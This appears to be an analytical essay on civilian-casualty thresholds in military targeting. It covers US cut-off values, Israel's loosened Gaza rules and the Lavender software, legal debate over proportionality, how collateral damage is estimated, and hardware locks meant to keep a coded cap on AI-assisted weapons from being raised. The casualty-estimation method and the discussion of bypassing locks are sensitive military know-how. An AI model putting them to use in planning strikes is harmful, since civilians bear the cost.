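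Officers and campaigners disliked the value for different reasons. Gersten thought a fixed number could not account for the confusion and split-second timing of war. David Deptula, a retired Air Force general, objected that a value of zero was far stricter than the law and, by prolonging the campaign, gave ISIS more time to commit atrocities. Marc Garlasco, a former Pentagon targeting officer who now advises the Dutch peace organisation PAX, saw little use in limiting forecast deaths when nobody checked the forecasts against the actual death toll.

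Garlasco said that a broader policy of civilian harm mitigation had replaced the casualty cut-off value. It includes training, tracking casualties, investigations and payments to victims. Much of this happens after a strike, whereas the cut-off value could interrupt a strike before it happened. Sarah Holewinski of Human Rights Watch wanted to keep the value or something like it because it forced officials to discuss, before entering a war, how many civilian deaths they would accept.

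American doctrine no longer includes a casualty threshold, but American forces still estimate collateral damage and commanders still have to judge proportionality. A particular campaign can still have a threshold, because those who write its rules of engagement can require a senior officer's approval for strikes above a given number of expected deaths. Those rules are usually secret, so outsiders cannot tell from doctrine alone whether a threshold applied in the 2026 campaign against Iran.

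### Israel's thresholds in Gaza

Kingsley (2024) and a team of New York Times reporters reconstructed the Israeli rules in *Israel loosened its rules to bomb Hamas fighters, killing many more civilians*. They reviewed dozens of military records, interviewed more than 100 soldiers and officials, and confirmed the contents of the orders with officers who knew them. Most interviewees were anonymous.

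The Israeli military had four risk levels for strikes. At level zero, officers could not endanger any civilians, and the next three levels allowed up to five, ten and twenty civilian deaths. In earlier wars in Gaza, officers often had to conclude that no civilian would be hurt. Sometimes they could risk five deaths, and only rarely ten or more. At 1 p.m. on 7 October 2023, hours after Hamas began the attack that killed up to 1,200 people in Israel, the high command made twenty the standard limit. Mid-ranking officers could now risk that many civilian deaths to strike even the lowest-ranking fighters while they were at home with their relatives. Officers needed a senior commander's permission only when the target was too close to a sensitive site such as a school or clinic, and they regularly got it.

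An order the next evening allowed strikes in Gaza to endanger a total of up to 500 civilians a day. The high command withdrew that limit two days later. Four officers involved in selecting targets said that senior generals, or sometimes politicians, also approved a few strikes on Hamas leaders that would each endanger more than 100 civilians.

The Israeli military later lowered the limits. From 5 November, officers needed special permission to endanger more than ten civilians when striking low-ranking militants who posed no imminent threat to Israeli infantry. By late January 2024, they needed it for nearly all strikes that endangered more than ten civilians, except those on the most senior commanders. Mid-ranking officers could still approve most strikes that endangered ten civilians or fewer, far more than they could usually risk before the war.

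The Israeli magazine +972 and its sister publication Local Call first reported these numbers in April 2024, in an investigation of Lavender. Fortune's (2024) summary describes Lavender as an AI-based system for identifying people to assassinate. In the copy of the investigation in the AI Incident Database, two sources claim that the army allowed up to 15 or 20 civilian deaths for every junior Hamas operative whom Lavender marked. According to Dawn, a source told +972 that those planning a strike on a battalion commander in December 2023 knew it would kill more than 100 civilians. The figure of 20 is better documented, since it matches the written order that the Times later described. The evidence linking that number to Lavender's markings is mainly the word of anonymous soldiers.

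The Israel Defense Forces (IDF) disputes that link. It told the Guardian that the system was "simply a database" for cross-referencing intelligence and did not contain a list of confirmed operatives whom soldiers could attack. It also denied approving strikes by category, saying its procedures require a separate assessment of military advantage and collateral damage for each target. It later acknowledged to the Times that its rules of engagement had changed after 7 October, but said its methods had consistently followed the law. That statement is compatible with a limit of 20, because an army can loosen its rules and still consider them lawful.

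Kingsley also describes Lavender as a database of suspected militants' phone numbers and home addresses. Officers combined it with software that compared the locations of phones with their owners' addresses. Three officers said that in some units, appearing in Lavender was enough to confirm someone as a militant. The IDF denied that this was its policy and said superiors would have overruled any analyst who relied on Lavender alone.

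A threshold for each strike does not limit the number of strikes, so it offers less protection as software finds more targets. Suppose an army allows up to 20 expected civilian deaths per strike, and its analysts can prepare ten targets a day. It can then carry out strikes expected to kill up to 200 civilians a day without asking for permission. If software raises the number of targets to 100, the maximum becomes 2,000 under the same threshold. The Israeli daily limit of 500 was the only reported limit on the total across strikes. Twenty-five strikes at the maximum of 20 each would have reached it.

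### Did the numbers restrain anyone?

The Cipher Brief's *Correcting the Record on the IDF and Lethal Targeting*, an opinion article replying to the Times, defends thresholds as a protection for civilians. It argues that as the danger to civilians rises, the decision moves to a commander with more experience and a wider view of the war. Even under a threshold of 20, it says, an officer must reject a strike expected to kill five civilians if five deaths would be excessive. The article adds that the Times left out the many strikes that commanders cancelled or suspended, but it gives no figure. Its writers had taken a fact-finding trip to Israel, where the IDF briefed them.

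Some of the evidence that low values restrained American strikes comes from people who disliked the restraint. Pilots, military leaders and congressional officials complained to BuzzFeed News that the policy of zero civilian casualties severely limited how many strikes they could make against ISIS. Chris Woods, who favored the restraint and was then director of the monitoring group Airwars, told Defense Daily there was strong evidence that civilian harm fell when the value was one or five, though the article does not include the data.

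Gersten recalls that during the ISIS campaign, when he expected a strike to exceed the value, he sometimes woke General Lloyd Austin, the head of Central Command, at night to request a value of 15. Austin told him "100 times out of 100" to do what he thought best. If Gersten remembers correctly, the review never stopped a strike he asked for. Having to ask may still have prevented other strikes, because an officer who has to wake a general will probably drop the weaker cases first. When there was time for a full discussion, it could take hours, and a moving target might be gone by then.

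An enemy that knows the limit can also change its behaviour. A former senior military official warned that if the president promises not to strike where civilians are present, militants will never travel without a woman and a child in the car. The limit could then put civilians in more danger.

The law requires a commander to weigh each attack on its own facts. Dorsey (2025) argues in *Proportionality under Pressure* that a fixed cut-off may gradually lead commanders to stop doing this and instead check whether the casualty estimate is below the number. Software that produces estimates quickly and presents them as optimised results could make this worse, leaving the commander to rubber-stamp a calculation.

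Some soldiers describe roughly what Dorsey fears. An intelligence official who was present told BuzzFeed News that an American drone operator, asked how his team decided when there were too many civilians near a target, replied, "As long as it's under 10, we're good to take the shot." Dorsey cites an Israeli source who told +972 that soldiers could, without special permission, bomb anyone who had recently worn a Hamas uniform, even if 20 civilians would die. In practice, the source said, "the principle of proportionality did not exist". Wright (2012), in *'Excessive' ambiguity*, recalls from his service as an American military lawyer in Iraq that legal advisers relied almost entirely on the rules of engagement and rarely heard in training that they should apply the law first. If the rules contain a number, officers with that habit will probably treat it as settling whether a strike is lawful.

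Michael Schmitt, a law professor at West Point, told the Times that mid-ranking officers might treat the daily limit of 500 as a quota to reach. Israeli officials said the limit was a precaution meant to cap the number of strikes. The overall figures show no sign that officers tried to reach the limit of 20 deaths in each attack. Israel fired nearly 30,000 munitions in the first seven weeks, and Gaza's health ministry counted more than 15,000 dead, including fighters, in the first two months. That is about one recorded death for every two munitions. The number per strike would be higher, because some strikes used several bombs and many bodies stayed under the rubble, but the average was probably still well below 20. Five officers did describe a different pressure, saying that many analysts were encouraged to propose a certain number of targets each day.

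The case that the threshold acted as a licence is stronger. Airwars recorded 136 strikes that each killed at least 15 people in October 2023, almost five times as many as in any comparable period it had documented anywhere. But the threshold was only one cause. In the same weeks, Israel also attacked many more kinds of target, often used one-ton bombs and largely stopped giving warnings.

These causes are hard to separate in the case of Shaldan al-Najjar, a commander in the militant group Islamic Jihad. Before bombing his home in 2014, the military telephoned neighbours and dropped a small warning projectile on the roof, and everyone, including al-Najjar, escaped. On 10 October 2023, it bombed a house he was visiting without warning, killing him and 20 members of his family. The higher casualty limit may have made the second strike easier to approve, but the order that raised it had also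 made warning projectiles optional.

A proper test of a casualty threshold's effect would compare similar strikes under different values, including proposed strikes that officers dropped before anyone approved them. Armies keep most of that information secret. The American military stopped in 2015 to investigate strikes in Afghanistan on the ground, according to Garlasco, and the Israeli military rarely tried to count the civilians it had killed, according to 11 officers. Without those counts, even an army would struggle to measure the effect of its thresholds from its own records.

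### A number that commanders can raise

Gersten telephoned Austin for permission to exceed the value in one strike, a positive override that left the value itself unchanged. The Israeli order of 7 October was more like a software update, because it changed what every mid-ranking officer could approve from then on. Senior commanders who previously had to approve a strike expected to kill fourteen people might no longer hear about it.

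The Israeli leadership acted quickly because it believed that the country's survival was at stake and feared a second invasion from Lebanon. A senior officer said that the military needed to strike thousands of targets in a short time, which meant letting officers below senior command approve strikes, according to Ynetnews. An article in The Cipher Brief treats this as unremarkable, since a limit from earlier, smaller operations need not suit a war against tens of thousands of fighters. But soldiers are angriest in the hours after a massacre, when they also have the least time to check their targets. Five senior officers described the mood with a Hebrew slang phrase for attacking without restraint. A limit that the high command can raise at such a moment gives civilians little protection when they may need it most.

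Militaries also lowered thresholds when civilian deaths became a problem for those in charge. The United States set a low value in Afghanistan because it feared a backlash, and Israel tightened its rules during an international outcry, when it was also running short of guidance kits for its bombs. A movable threshold can therefore restrain an officer who would accept more civilian deaths than his superiors would, but not the superiors themselves, who removed the daily limit of 500 after two days.

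## How would a casualty threshold for a machine be set?

Someone has to choose the limit of ten civilian deaths before the brigade's software finds the rocket launcher. The law sets no figure, because whether civilian harm is "excessive" depends on the military advantage as well as the number of deaths. So the army has to base its limit on something else. It also needs a way to estimate the deaths that the software will compare with that limit.

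### Can anyone put "excessive" into numbers?

Civilian deaths can be counted, but military advantage is hard to quantify, as Sari explains in *Indiscriminate attacks and the proportionality rule* (2025). Destroying a tank that is firing at friendly troops brings a much greater advantage than destroying an obsolete tank in a warehouse. An army could give each tank a score, but choosing the scores would require the same judgement they were meant to replace.

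A fixed ratio of civilians to targets has a similar problem. Sari, a law professor at the University of Exeter, asks whether it should be 2 to 1, 3 to 1 or 10 to 1, and finds no principle for choosing. He cites the German prosecutors who investigated Colonel Georg Klein over a 2009 air strike in Afghanistan and did not consider several dozen civilian deaths excessive, given the military objectives it hit. *In Honor of Françoise Hampson*, an essay from the Lieber Institute, a law-of-war centre at West Point, notes that the law does not automatically forbid an attack that kills six combatants and seven civilians. Killing the commander of a major enemy unit might justify substantial civilian harm, but killing a few soldiers far from the front might not justify any.

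Ratios still appear in public argument. According to JURIST's *Gaza Exposes the Limits and Dangers of IHL’s Proportionality Rule* (2025), an Israeli spokesman treated two civilians killed for every combatant as "proportionate". He may have been talking about the war as a whole, which falls under the separate law of self-defence. A low average across a war could still include strikes that each killed fifty civilians to reach one minor fighter.

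In a 2024 article in the Journal of Conflict and Security Law, Luigi Daniele, an Italian law professor, proposed a reading of the law with a numerical element. He argued that civilian harm is "incidental", and so falls under the rule of proportionality, only if it is the lesser effect of an attack. On his reading, if civilian deaths are the main result the attacker foresees, the attack is indiscriminate and therefore unlawful, whatever its military advantage. His example is bombing a high-rise full of civilians because an enemy unit is in the basement.

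In a reply in the same journal, Sari took Daniele to mean that an attack must harm fewer civilians and civilian objects than military objectives. Under that test, firing a grenade at an armoured vehicle would be unlawful if the explosion would also break a streetlight. Sari added that Daniele had misread a provision on area bombing. Its phrase about a "similar concentration" of civilians compares towns with other populated places and does not concern the ratio of civilians to targets.

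Daniele and Sari continued the argument in the summer of 2026. Daniele (2026), in *A rejoinder to the incidental civilian harm debate, part I*, replied that his example referred to Israel's attacks on residential towers in Gaza, where the attackers knew that the deaths of residents would far outweigh any effect on fighters. He also objected to Sari's description of incidental harm as "fortuitous", because the law requires attackers to calculate it. Sari (2026), in *What We Are Really Arguing About*, conceded the point about that word but maintained that no particular death toll turns incidental harm into a direct attack, though a very high one can be evidence that the attacker meant to hit civilians. He thinks levelling a full tower to reach a handful of fighters would almost certainly be unlawful anyway, so the two disagree mainly about which rule it breaks.

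The strict test that Sari criticises would be easy to program. The software would count civilians and targets, and block the strike unless there were fewer civilians than targets. It would forbid the attack on the single launcher if even one civilian was likely to die, and Sari is probably right that armies would ignore such a rule. Daniele's 2026 wording, about crowds of hundreds killed to reach a handful of combatants, is more persuasive, but it does not set a threshold between one death and hundreds.

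### What a fixed cap can do

A cap can still work as a limit stricter than the law. Let E be the estimated deaths from a strike, C the cap, and L the most deaths that a reasonable commander could accept for this particular target. Nobody can look L up, because it stands for the commander's judgement. If she applies the law and the software applies the cap, the strike goes ahead only when

E ≤ L and E ≤ C

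The cap can then block lawful strikes but cannot make an unlawful one lawful. If C is ten, the cap blocks the launcher strike at fourteen expected deaths, even if the commander could lawfully accept twenty.

An autonomous weapon that checks only the cap is more dangerous. Suppose a drone with a cap of ten finds a burnt-out launcher and estimates that an attack would kill three civilians. L is zero because the wreck has no military value, but the drone attacks because three is below ten. The cap can replace the commander's judgement only if C is no higher than the lowest L among the targets the weapon might attack. If the weapon can mistake a wreck for a working launcher, the lowest L is zero, so C must be zero too.

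The duty to take precautions still applies below the cap. If two warheads would do the same job, but one would kill eight people and the other would kill two, the commander has to choose the second. Software that stops comparing weapons once estimated deaths drop below ten would miss this difference.

American doctrine treats the estimate as advice. The Joint Chiefs of Staff instruction of 2015 says that the estimation method should not be the "sole justification to impede or delay fires" on a lawful target, and that it does not limit self-defence. A hardcoded cap would hold fire on the estimate alone. Its designers could add an exception for self-defence, but *Benchmarks for Reducing Civilian Harm in Armed Conflict* (Margulies, 2023) says that some American units avoided the usual checks by relying too heavily on claims of imminent danger. The brigade commander could make such a claim in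 good faith, because the enemy launcher may fire again in twenty minutes.

### How analysts estimate the harm

The American method is the best documented, and Sari notes that NATO, the European Union and several other states also use it. The current version is classified, but the 2015 instruction sets out an earlier one in detail. The Joint Chiefs of Staff (2026) syllabus for an August 2026 training course still lists a casualty worksheet and tables of weapon effects among its materials.

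Analysts begin by drawing a danger area around the target, using a radius from the weapon tables. At the first three levels of analysis, a person standing in the open beyond this radius has less than a 10 percent chance of a serious wound. The radius also allows for errors in where the weapon lands and in the target's recorded position. If 90 percent of weapons land within 6 metres of the aimpoint, and 90 percent of recorded target positions are within 8 metres of the true position, analysts combine the two errors as √(6² + 8²) = 10 metres.

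If the danger area contains no civilian buildings or other protected objects, the analysts rate the risk low and stop. Otherwise they move to the next level and try a particular warhead and fuze. At level four, the weapon usually has to explode underground or inside the target, so that earth or walls absorb the fragments. If civilian buildings are still in danger, the analysts go on to level five. Some targets require level five in any case, such as those with both military and civilian uses or with unwilling human shields. At this level the analysts estimate casualties:

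casualties = (affected floor area ÷ 1,000) × people per 1,000 square feet × casualty factor

The population figures come from regional tables, which give separate densities for each type of building during the day, at night and during special events such as religious holidays. For people indoors, the casualty factor is 1 if the inner half of the danger radius reaches their building and 0.25 if only the outer half does. Analysts add the results for all the buildings and round up.

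The sheet can produce the brigade's estimate of fourteen with some invented figures. Suppose the apartment block has five floors of 4,000 square feet, or 20,000 in total, and 35 percent of that, or 7,000 square feet, is in the danger area. If the table gives two people per 1,000 square feet by day and the factor is 1, the estimate is 7 × 2 × 1 = 14. A smaller warhead that endangers 20 percent of the building lowers the estimate to eight. At night, with four people per 1,000 square feet, the estimate for the smaller warhead would be sixteen, so under a limit of ten the American procedure would mark the target "Day attack only". The American estimate includes the injured as well as the dead, so the same limit would be stricter there than in the brigade's software.

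The patrol's report that the residents have left would replace the figure from the table, since the instruction gives priority to current local information. The estimate would fall to zero, but it would remain valid only while someone kept watching the building, because residents who left in the morning could return by midday.

### What the estimate leaves out

The method assumes that weapons work as designed, and it leaves out people who happen to be walking or driving past. It also excludes secondary explosions, an obvious danger when the target is a loaded rocket launcher, although the instruction tells commanders to bear that risk in mind.

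Direct fire from tanks, and from aircraft guns up to 105 millimetres, requires no estimate. The method also excludes the single rounds artillery crews fire to find the range. A cap that depends on this estimate would never apply to some of the weapons soldiers use most in towns. It would also miss small risks to many people. If fifty people are standing just outside the danger area and each has a 5 percent chance of a serious wound, an average of 2.5 will be seriously wounded, but analysts can still rate the risk as low.

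Other harm appears days or weeks later. If the strike also cuts a hospital's water pipe, patients who die the following week will not appear on the casualty sheet. EJIL: Talk!'s *Joint Symposium*, which discusses a report on proportionality by the London policy institute Chatham House, lists this "knock-on" harm among the main open questions.

### Average deaths and rare disasters

A threshold also has to define what its number measures. Suppose a strike has a 90 percent chance of killing nobody and a 10 percent chance of killing 40 people, perhaps because they sometimes shelter in the basement next door. The expected number of deaths is the average over many such strikes:

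0.9 × 0 + 0.1 × 40 = 4

The strike passes a cap of five expected deaths, although it can never kill exactly four people. It fails a rule that allows at most a 5 percent chance of killing more than five, because the chance is 10 percent. Each rule can miss strikes that the other would stop:

| Possible outcome of the strike | Expected deaths | Cap of 5 expected deaths | At most a 5% chance of more than 5 deaths | Expected deaths in 200 such strikes |
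|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10% chance of 40 deaths, otherwise none | 4 | Passes | Fails | 800 |
| 5 deaths for certain | 5 | Passes | Passes | 1,000 |
| 4% chance of 200 deaths, otherwise none | 8 | Fails | Passes | 1,600 |
| 4% chance of 100 deaths, otherwise none | 4 | Passes | Passes | 800 |

"Expected" means something different in law. Sari reads it as harm that is probable or likely. On that reading, the 40 deaths might not count, since the most likely result is that nobody dies. A cap on the mathematical average would then be stricter than the law, because the average also counts unlikely deaths, weighted by their probability.

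Each strike like the first one in the table passes the cap of five, but 200 of them would cause 800 expected deaths. If the strikes are independent, about twenty will go wrong, and the total will probably fall between 480 and 1,120 deaths. The range is wider if the same mistake, such as using an old map that leaves out the basements, affects many of them. A commander who has ordered only ten such strikes has a 35 percent chance of having seen no deaths, and might reasonably conclude that the estimates are too high.

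### The choices behind the number

The first decision is who sets the threshold. Under the 2015 instruction, American regional commanders can issue their own thresholds within the law and national guidance. A software supplier is badly placed to set one because it cannot know the military value of targets in a future war. It could hardcode the comparison between expected casualties and the threshold and let the state supply the number, but the protection would then depend on who can change that number later.

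The army must also decide whether to cap expected deaths per strike or in total. The Lieber Institute essay finds no legal basis for adding up civilian harm across separate attacks, so a cumulative cap would be a policy choice. With a limit of 100 expected deaths a month, the software would allow 25 of the strikes in the first row of the table and block the next, even if it was the most important. If the cap applies only to each strike, staff can avoid it by splitting an attack expected to kill twelve people into two strikes with estimates of six, unless the software treats strikes on the same building as one.

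A single threshold for all targets is simple, but one low enough for a lone rifleman will probably block attacks on a missile battery that the law would allow. Separate thresholds for each class of target fit the law better, and they matter most for an autonomous weapon, which has no commander to judge the particular strike. But they also give staff a reason to overstate a target's importance. If the software allows no civilian deaths in a strike on an ordinary fighter and ten in a strike on a commander, staff may record some ordinary fighters as commanders.

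Armies could also count some civilians more heavily. Provost and Wijenayake (2024), in *Collateral Kids*, argue that the law itself requires commanders to give children's lives greater weight. Sari says the rule doesn't distinguish between types of civilian but may be compatible with giving some a higher value. If each child counted as two, a strike expected to kill five adults and five children would count as fifteen deaths and exceed a cap of ten. The American method could rarely supply the necessary facts, because its tables contain no ages and it has "no precise means" of predicting who the civilians will be. For hospital patients, a separate cap of zero on hospital buildings would be easier to apply, because the software would need only the buildings' locations.

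Finally, the software needs an instruction for when no estimate is possible, so that a blank field does not count as zero. When nobody knows who lives in a tent, the American rules avoid this by using the population density of a poor rural home. A hardcoded constraint could use a similar default or block the strike. Blocking protects people in places the army knows little about, but it also stops attacks on isolated positions whenever the database is incomplete, and soldiers would soon want a way around it.

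### How far off are the estimates?

Testing an estimate requires a forecast from before the strike and a reliable count afterwards. Armies seldom publish their forecasts, so outsiders usually compare their own counts with the deaths that an army admits. In 2017 Azmat Khan and Anand Gopal made this comparison for the New York Times Magazine. They visited the sites of 103 air strikes in three parts of northern Iraq and found that about one in five had killed civilians. The American-led coalition had acknowledged civilian deaths in about one of every 157 of its strikes in Iraq. The three areas may not represent the whole campaign, and the coalition may have predicted deaths that it did not acknowledge. But the cut-off value for most targets was zero until the end of 2016, so staff had probably forecast no civilian casualties for many of the strikes that killed civilians.

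Investigations of single strikes help to explain such errors. A Dutch inquiry into a 2016 air strike on Mosul, described on Just Security's *Armed Conflict* page, found that outdated intelligence and weak assessments had led to civilian deaths. In August 2021, an American drone strike in Kabul killed ten civilians. Margulies reports that the US Air Force's inspector general blamed, among other things, a lack of high-resolution video and confirmation bias, the tendency to read new evidence as support for existing beliefs. A casualty formula cannot correct for civilians whom nobody has noticed.

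The Pentagon says its process is rigorous and it regularly updates the method with analysis of past strikes, according to Defense Daily. Margulies, however, cites a finding by the research organisation RAND that the US military lacked the structures to monitor trends in civilian harm over time. Without such structures, the Pentagon would have trouble telling whether its updates made the estimates more accurate.

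A coded cap can produce the wrong decision when the casualty estimate is too high or too low. If the patrol is right and the building is empty, the estimate of fourteen blocks a strike that would have killed nobody. An estimate of eight permits a strike that may kill dozens if there is a wedding inside. If the software consistently predicts half the true number of deaths, a cap of ten works like a cap of twenty. Defense Daily quotes an argument that a better model would help with both problems by removing false alarms and correcting systematic underestimates.

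Wrongful permissions are easier to discover than wrongful blocks, provided that someone counts the dead. A blocked strike leaves no deaths to count, so an army that reviews only the strikes it carries out will learn little about its overestimates. If staff rerun a borderline estimate with different assumptions until it drops below a cap of ten, the strikes that pass will tend to be those with estimates that are too low, even if nobody intends this. The software could reduce this risk by requiring the upper end of the likely range to stay under the cap. An estimate of six with a range of zero to twenty would then fail, but more strikes would be wrongly blocked.

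AI could improve the parts of the estimate that depend on watching people. Margulies suggests that it could help planners learn when civilians usually come and go, and warn them if someone unexpected appears at the target. This would particularly help to account for passers-by, whom the American method leaves out. But cameras cannot see people in basements, and a faster calculation will not correct errors in the population table it uses.

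Israel's use of software in Gaza illustrates the risk of applying a casualty threshold to an estimate. A source told the magazine +972 that if the army thought half of a neighbourhood's residents had left, the program counted a house with ten usual residents as containing five people. That may be right on average, but families tend to leave together, so each house is more likely to contain ten people or none. Under a cap of five, the software would permit a strike on every such house, including those where all ten were still at home. The source said that, to save time, the army did not check how many people were actually inside. *The erosion of human(e) judgement in targeting* (2026) argues that relying too heavily on computational models could also make civilian harm seem normal.

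### Proposals for a coded threshold

Arkin's ethical governor contains a coded threshold, but its table uses levels of damage such as "low" and "medium" and gives no number of deaths. The American instruction is closer to a usable program, because its quick guide ends with a check of whether the casualty estimate is less than or equal to the cut-off value, which a programmer could code in one line. But the cut-off value comes from the rules of engagement, and the instruction contains no guidance on what it should be.

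Margulies prefers benchmarks to fixed numbers. A military would set goals and try to match or restore its best past performance, and figures would be only one of its measures. He also borrows procedures from administrative law, including a "civilian impact statement" on a policy's effects, a reasoned explanation of the choice, and a chance for outside organisations to comment. Under these procedures, the defence ministry would have to explain why it chose ten rather than five for the brigade's software and estimate how many deaths each figure would allow over a whole campaign.

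## Can a constraint be locked against orders and software updates?

Suppose a brigade's software enforces the defence ministry's limit of ten expected civilian deaths. A month later the war is going badly, and someone wants to raise the limit to thirty. Whether a lock can prevent this depends on whether that person is an operator, a commander, the supplier or someone acting for the state.

### The operator and the commander

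The operator is the easiest person to stop from overriding a constraint, because a hardcoded limit does not appear in the settings menu. But on an ordinary computer the limit is stored in program files, which anyone with enough access can replace. Designers who want more protection move the check that enforces the limit into separate hardware.

A physical interlock is a part that blocks the path by which an action takes effect until some condition holds. A microwave oven has one that cuts the power when the door opens. In a loitering munition, an interlock could keep the warhead inert unless the strike has passed the constraint check. In the brigade's software, it could sit on the data link to the guns. An interlock secures only the path it blocks. The munition has one warhead, so the interlock covers everything the munition can do, but someone in the brigade can also pass on the launcher's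 coordinates by telephone.

A separate safety processor, a small computer that runs only the check, can signal the interlock to open. Petrie and Aarne (2025), in *Technical Options for Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees*, describe one for the chips that train and run large AI models. Outsiders can examine such a processor more easily than a whole AI chip because it is simpler and its maker can publish the design without revealing trade secrets. Petrie and Aarne also suggest using three processors from different manufacturers and following the majority, so that a hidden flaw in one cannot determine the outcome. With a safety processor, the brigade's technicians could replace the targeting software every week without changing the comparison with ten.

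This protects less than it seems to, because the targeting software supplies the number that the processor compares with ten. If a new version of that software halves its estimates, the expected deaths in the apartment block fall from fourteen to seven, and the interlock opens. To prevent this, the designer would have to move the whole estimate, along with its tables of population and weapon effects, onto the safety processor, which would then no longer be small or easy to examine.

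The designer must also decide where to store the rule. Nobody can rewrite read-only memory after it leaves the factory, so the only way to change a rule stored there is to replace the part. Most designers want some way to correct mistakes, so they use rewritable memory and make the device accept only signed updates.

A digital signature depends on a pair of very long numbers called keys. The signer keeps the private key secret and uses it to compute a signature from the update. The device stores the matching public key, which can check signatures but cannot make them. If anyone changes even one character of the update, the signature no longer matches, so a technician cannot change the limit in a signed version from ten to thirty. Devices with secure boot repeat the check each time they start.

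Signatures alone don't stop someone from reinstalling an older version of the software. If last year's version had a limit of thirty, reinstalling it would restore that limit, because its signature is still valid. Rollback protection prevents this by storing a version number in secure memory and refusing older versions.

These measures also work against the commander. She can order a technician to install a version with a limit of thirty, but even a willing technician cannot produce a signature that the device will accept unless someone in the brigade has the private key. This is a reason to keep the key far from the front.

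She might then order him to open the device. A tamper-evident enclosure shows that someone has opened it, like the seal on a medicine bottle. A tamper-responsive enclosure has sensors in its walls, and when they detect a breach, it erases the secret keys or permanently disables the chip. Petrie and Aarne consider tamper evidence sufficient for checking what an owner has done in the past. A guarantee about the future requires a tamper-responsive enclosure, because an owner who no longer cares about being caught will break the seal, and a commander who expects rockets to hit a town within twenty minutes may not care.

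Tamper response is harder to use on a battlefield than in a data centre. The sensors need a battery to keep working when the power is off, and a false alarm could disable a weapon that nobody tampered with. Petrie and Aarne want false alarms to be rare even for equipment in a rack, which isn't exposed to the rough roads and nearby explosions that a drone has to survive.

Attestation lets people elsewhere detect a software change. The device uses a secret key in its hardware to sign a report of the software it is running, and headquarters compares the report with the approved version. If someone had installed a limit of thirty, the next report would show it. But Petrie and Aarne point out that these reports don't stop an owner from running different software. Someone also has to receive the report before the strike, which may be impossible if a loitering munition has lost its radio link.

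The report may not cover the whole weapon, either. According to Asmussen (2026), attestation can prove a device's integrity and show that its sensor data can be trusted, but only if every processor involved has the necessary protection. At present, only some general-purpose processors have it. Drones often use a specialised chip to recognise images, so a report might confirm the limit of ten without showing that someone had replaced the recognition software.

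### The supplier

On consumer devices, the manufacturer usually holds the key that signs updates. If the brigade's supplier also holds that key, none of these locks prevents it from changing the limit. It could raise the limit to thirty because a customer asked, or lower it to zero because company policy had changed.

*Preserving Decision Sovereignty in Military AI* (Wei and Shu, 2026) is mainly concerned with suppliers that restrict an army. A supplier can write limits on use into the model or the terms of service, release an update that makes the model less likely to process certain requests, or withdraw the service. The paper's main example is Anthropic, which the Pentagon treated as a supply-chain risk after the two disagreed about limits on autonomous weapons and domestic surveillance.

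Wei and Shu propose that the state own the part of the system that contains the constraints, keeps the logs and authorises action. The supplier's models would be replaceable parts behind it, and the state would decide when to install a new version or return to an old one. Their argument is conceptual, and they have not tested the design.

This arrangement would transfer control from the supplier to the state, so it would benefit civilians only if the state is more careful than the supplier. It would stop the supplier from quietly raising the brigade's limit, but it would also make the supplier's own safeguards easy to remove. If a model has learned to refuse unlawful requests, those refusals are lost when the state replaces the model.

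Alternatively, the device could require signatures from both the ministry and the supplier, so that neither could change the limit alone. Either could then block a repair, and the supplier could still withdraw its model. Wei and Shu note that a system that stops working after such a withdrawal may be safer than one that continues without its checks, but they call it strategically brittle if the army has no replacement for the model.

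### Three keys out of five

A device can require more than two signatures. In the scheme that Petrie and Aarne describe, the device stores a list of n keyholders and installs an update once k of them have signed it. It computes a short fingerprint of the update, then checks that each signature matches the fingerprint and comes from a keyholder on the list whom it has not already counted.

Suppose the brigade's system installs an update only if three of five keyholders sign it. The keyholders are the head of the army's targeting branch, its chief lawyer, the head of procurement, an air force safety officer and a general at joint headquarters. They have different jobs and expertise, but the chief of the defence staff appoints all five. After a massacre he wants a limit of thirty and orders them to sign the update. If two refuse, the other three are enough. If three refuse, he replaces one of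 them with an officer who will sign. The device then has three valid signatures and installs the update, as designed.

Some invented figures show how much the keyholders' independence matters. Suppose each of them has a 20 percent chance of approving an unjustified increase. If they decide independently, the chance that at least three approve is

10 × 0.2³ × 0.8² + 5 × 0.2⁴ × 0.8 + 0.2⁵ ≈ 0.058

or about 6 percent. If all five obey the chief, and there is a 20 percent chance that he orders the increase, the chance is 20 percent, the same as with a single key. The extra keys still help against a thief who steals one, or against one officer acting alone.

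Giving some keys to people outside the government matters only if they hold enough of them to block an update. These outside holders might be a parliamentary committee, the supplier or a foreign inspectorate. If an update requires k signatures from n keys, blocking it takes n − k + 1 refusals. In the table, "government" includes the armed forces and the ministry.

| Government keys | Outside keys | Signatures required | Can outside holders stop the government from raising the limit? |
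|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 0 | 3 | No, there are none |
| 3 | 2 | 3 | No, even if both refuse |
| 2 | 3 | 3 | Yes, if all three refuse |
| 3 | 2 | 4 | Yes, if both refuse |
| 4 | 1 | 5 | Yes, the only one can refuse |

The same refusals would block a repair. An outside holder needs contracts or statutes that let it refuse, because otherwise the government could order it to sign.

The list of keyholders needs protection as well. Petrie and Aarne note that an update could change who approves later updates. Three signers could therefore install a new list made up only of the chief's staff, and the other two keyholders would lose any say. The designer can prevent this by requiring more signatures for changes to the list than for changes to the limit.

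*International Security Applications of Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees* (2025) considers a scheme in which the keyholders are major states and all of them must sign each new version of the rules. Each version would expire after, for example, three months, and a device without a newer one would lock down. This would force owners to install corrections, but it would also let one keyholder disable everyone's devices by refusing to sign. To prevent that, the paper proposes letting a majority of keyholders extend the existing version.

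An army would probably reject weapons that stop working when a parliamentary committee misses a deadline. The brigade's limit stays in force without an expiry date because the device keeps the old rule until enough people sign a new one. An expiry date would mainly help when the old rule was faulty and a unit had neglected to install the correction.

### Coded locks on nuclear weapons

Governments have long locked weapons against their own soldiers. A permissive action link is a coded lock that prevents a nuclear weapon from being armed without the code. In the early 1960s, the United States was placing nuclear weapons with NATO forces in Europe. President Kennedy and his national security adviser, McGeorge Bundy, worried about the weapons' security and stopped sending them to the allies until plans for the locks were under way, according to the National Security Archive, which publishes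 declassified documents. American officials wanted to prevent "an Ally Seizing a Weapon" or "a Psychotic Attempt to Fire One".

The White House's *National Security Action Memorandum No. 160* (1962) committed the government to buying such devices for all nuclear weapons sent to NATO commands, whether for American or allied forces.

The code locks on American nuclear weapons in Europe prevent an officer at a base, or a host government that seizes a weapon, from arming it without the code. They do not bind the American government, which has the codes. *Demonstrating Restraint* (Patell and Guest, 2026) notes in a footnote that the locks determine whether an individual can launch a weapon but do not prevent the military as a whole from doing so. Patell and Guest still see the locks as evidence that a state can credibly lock certain weapons.

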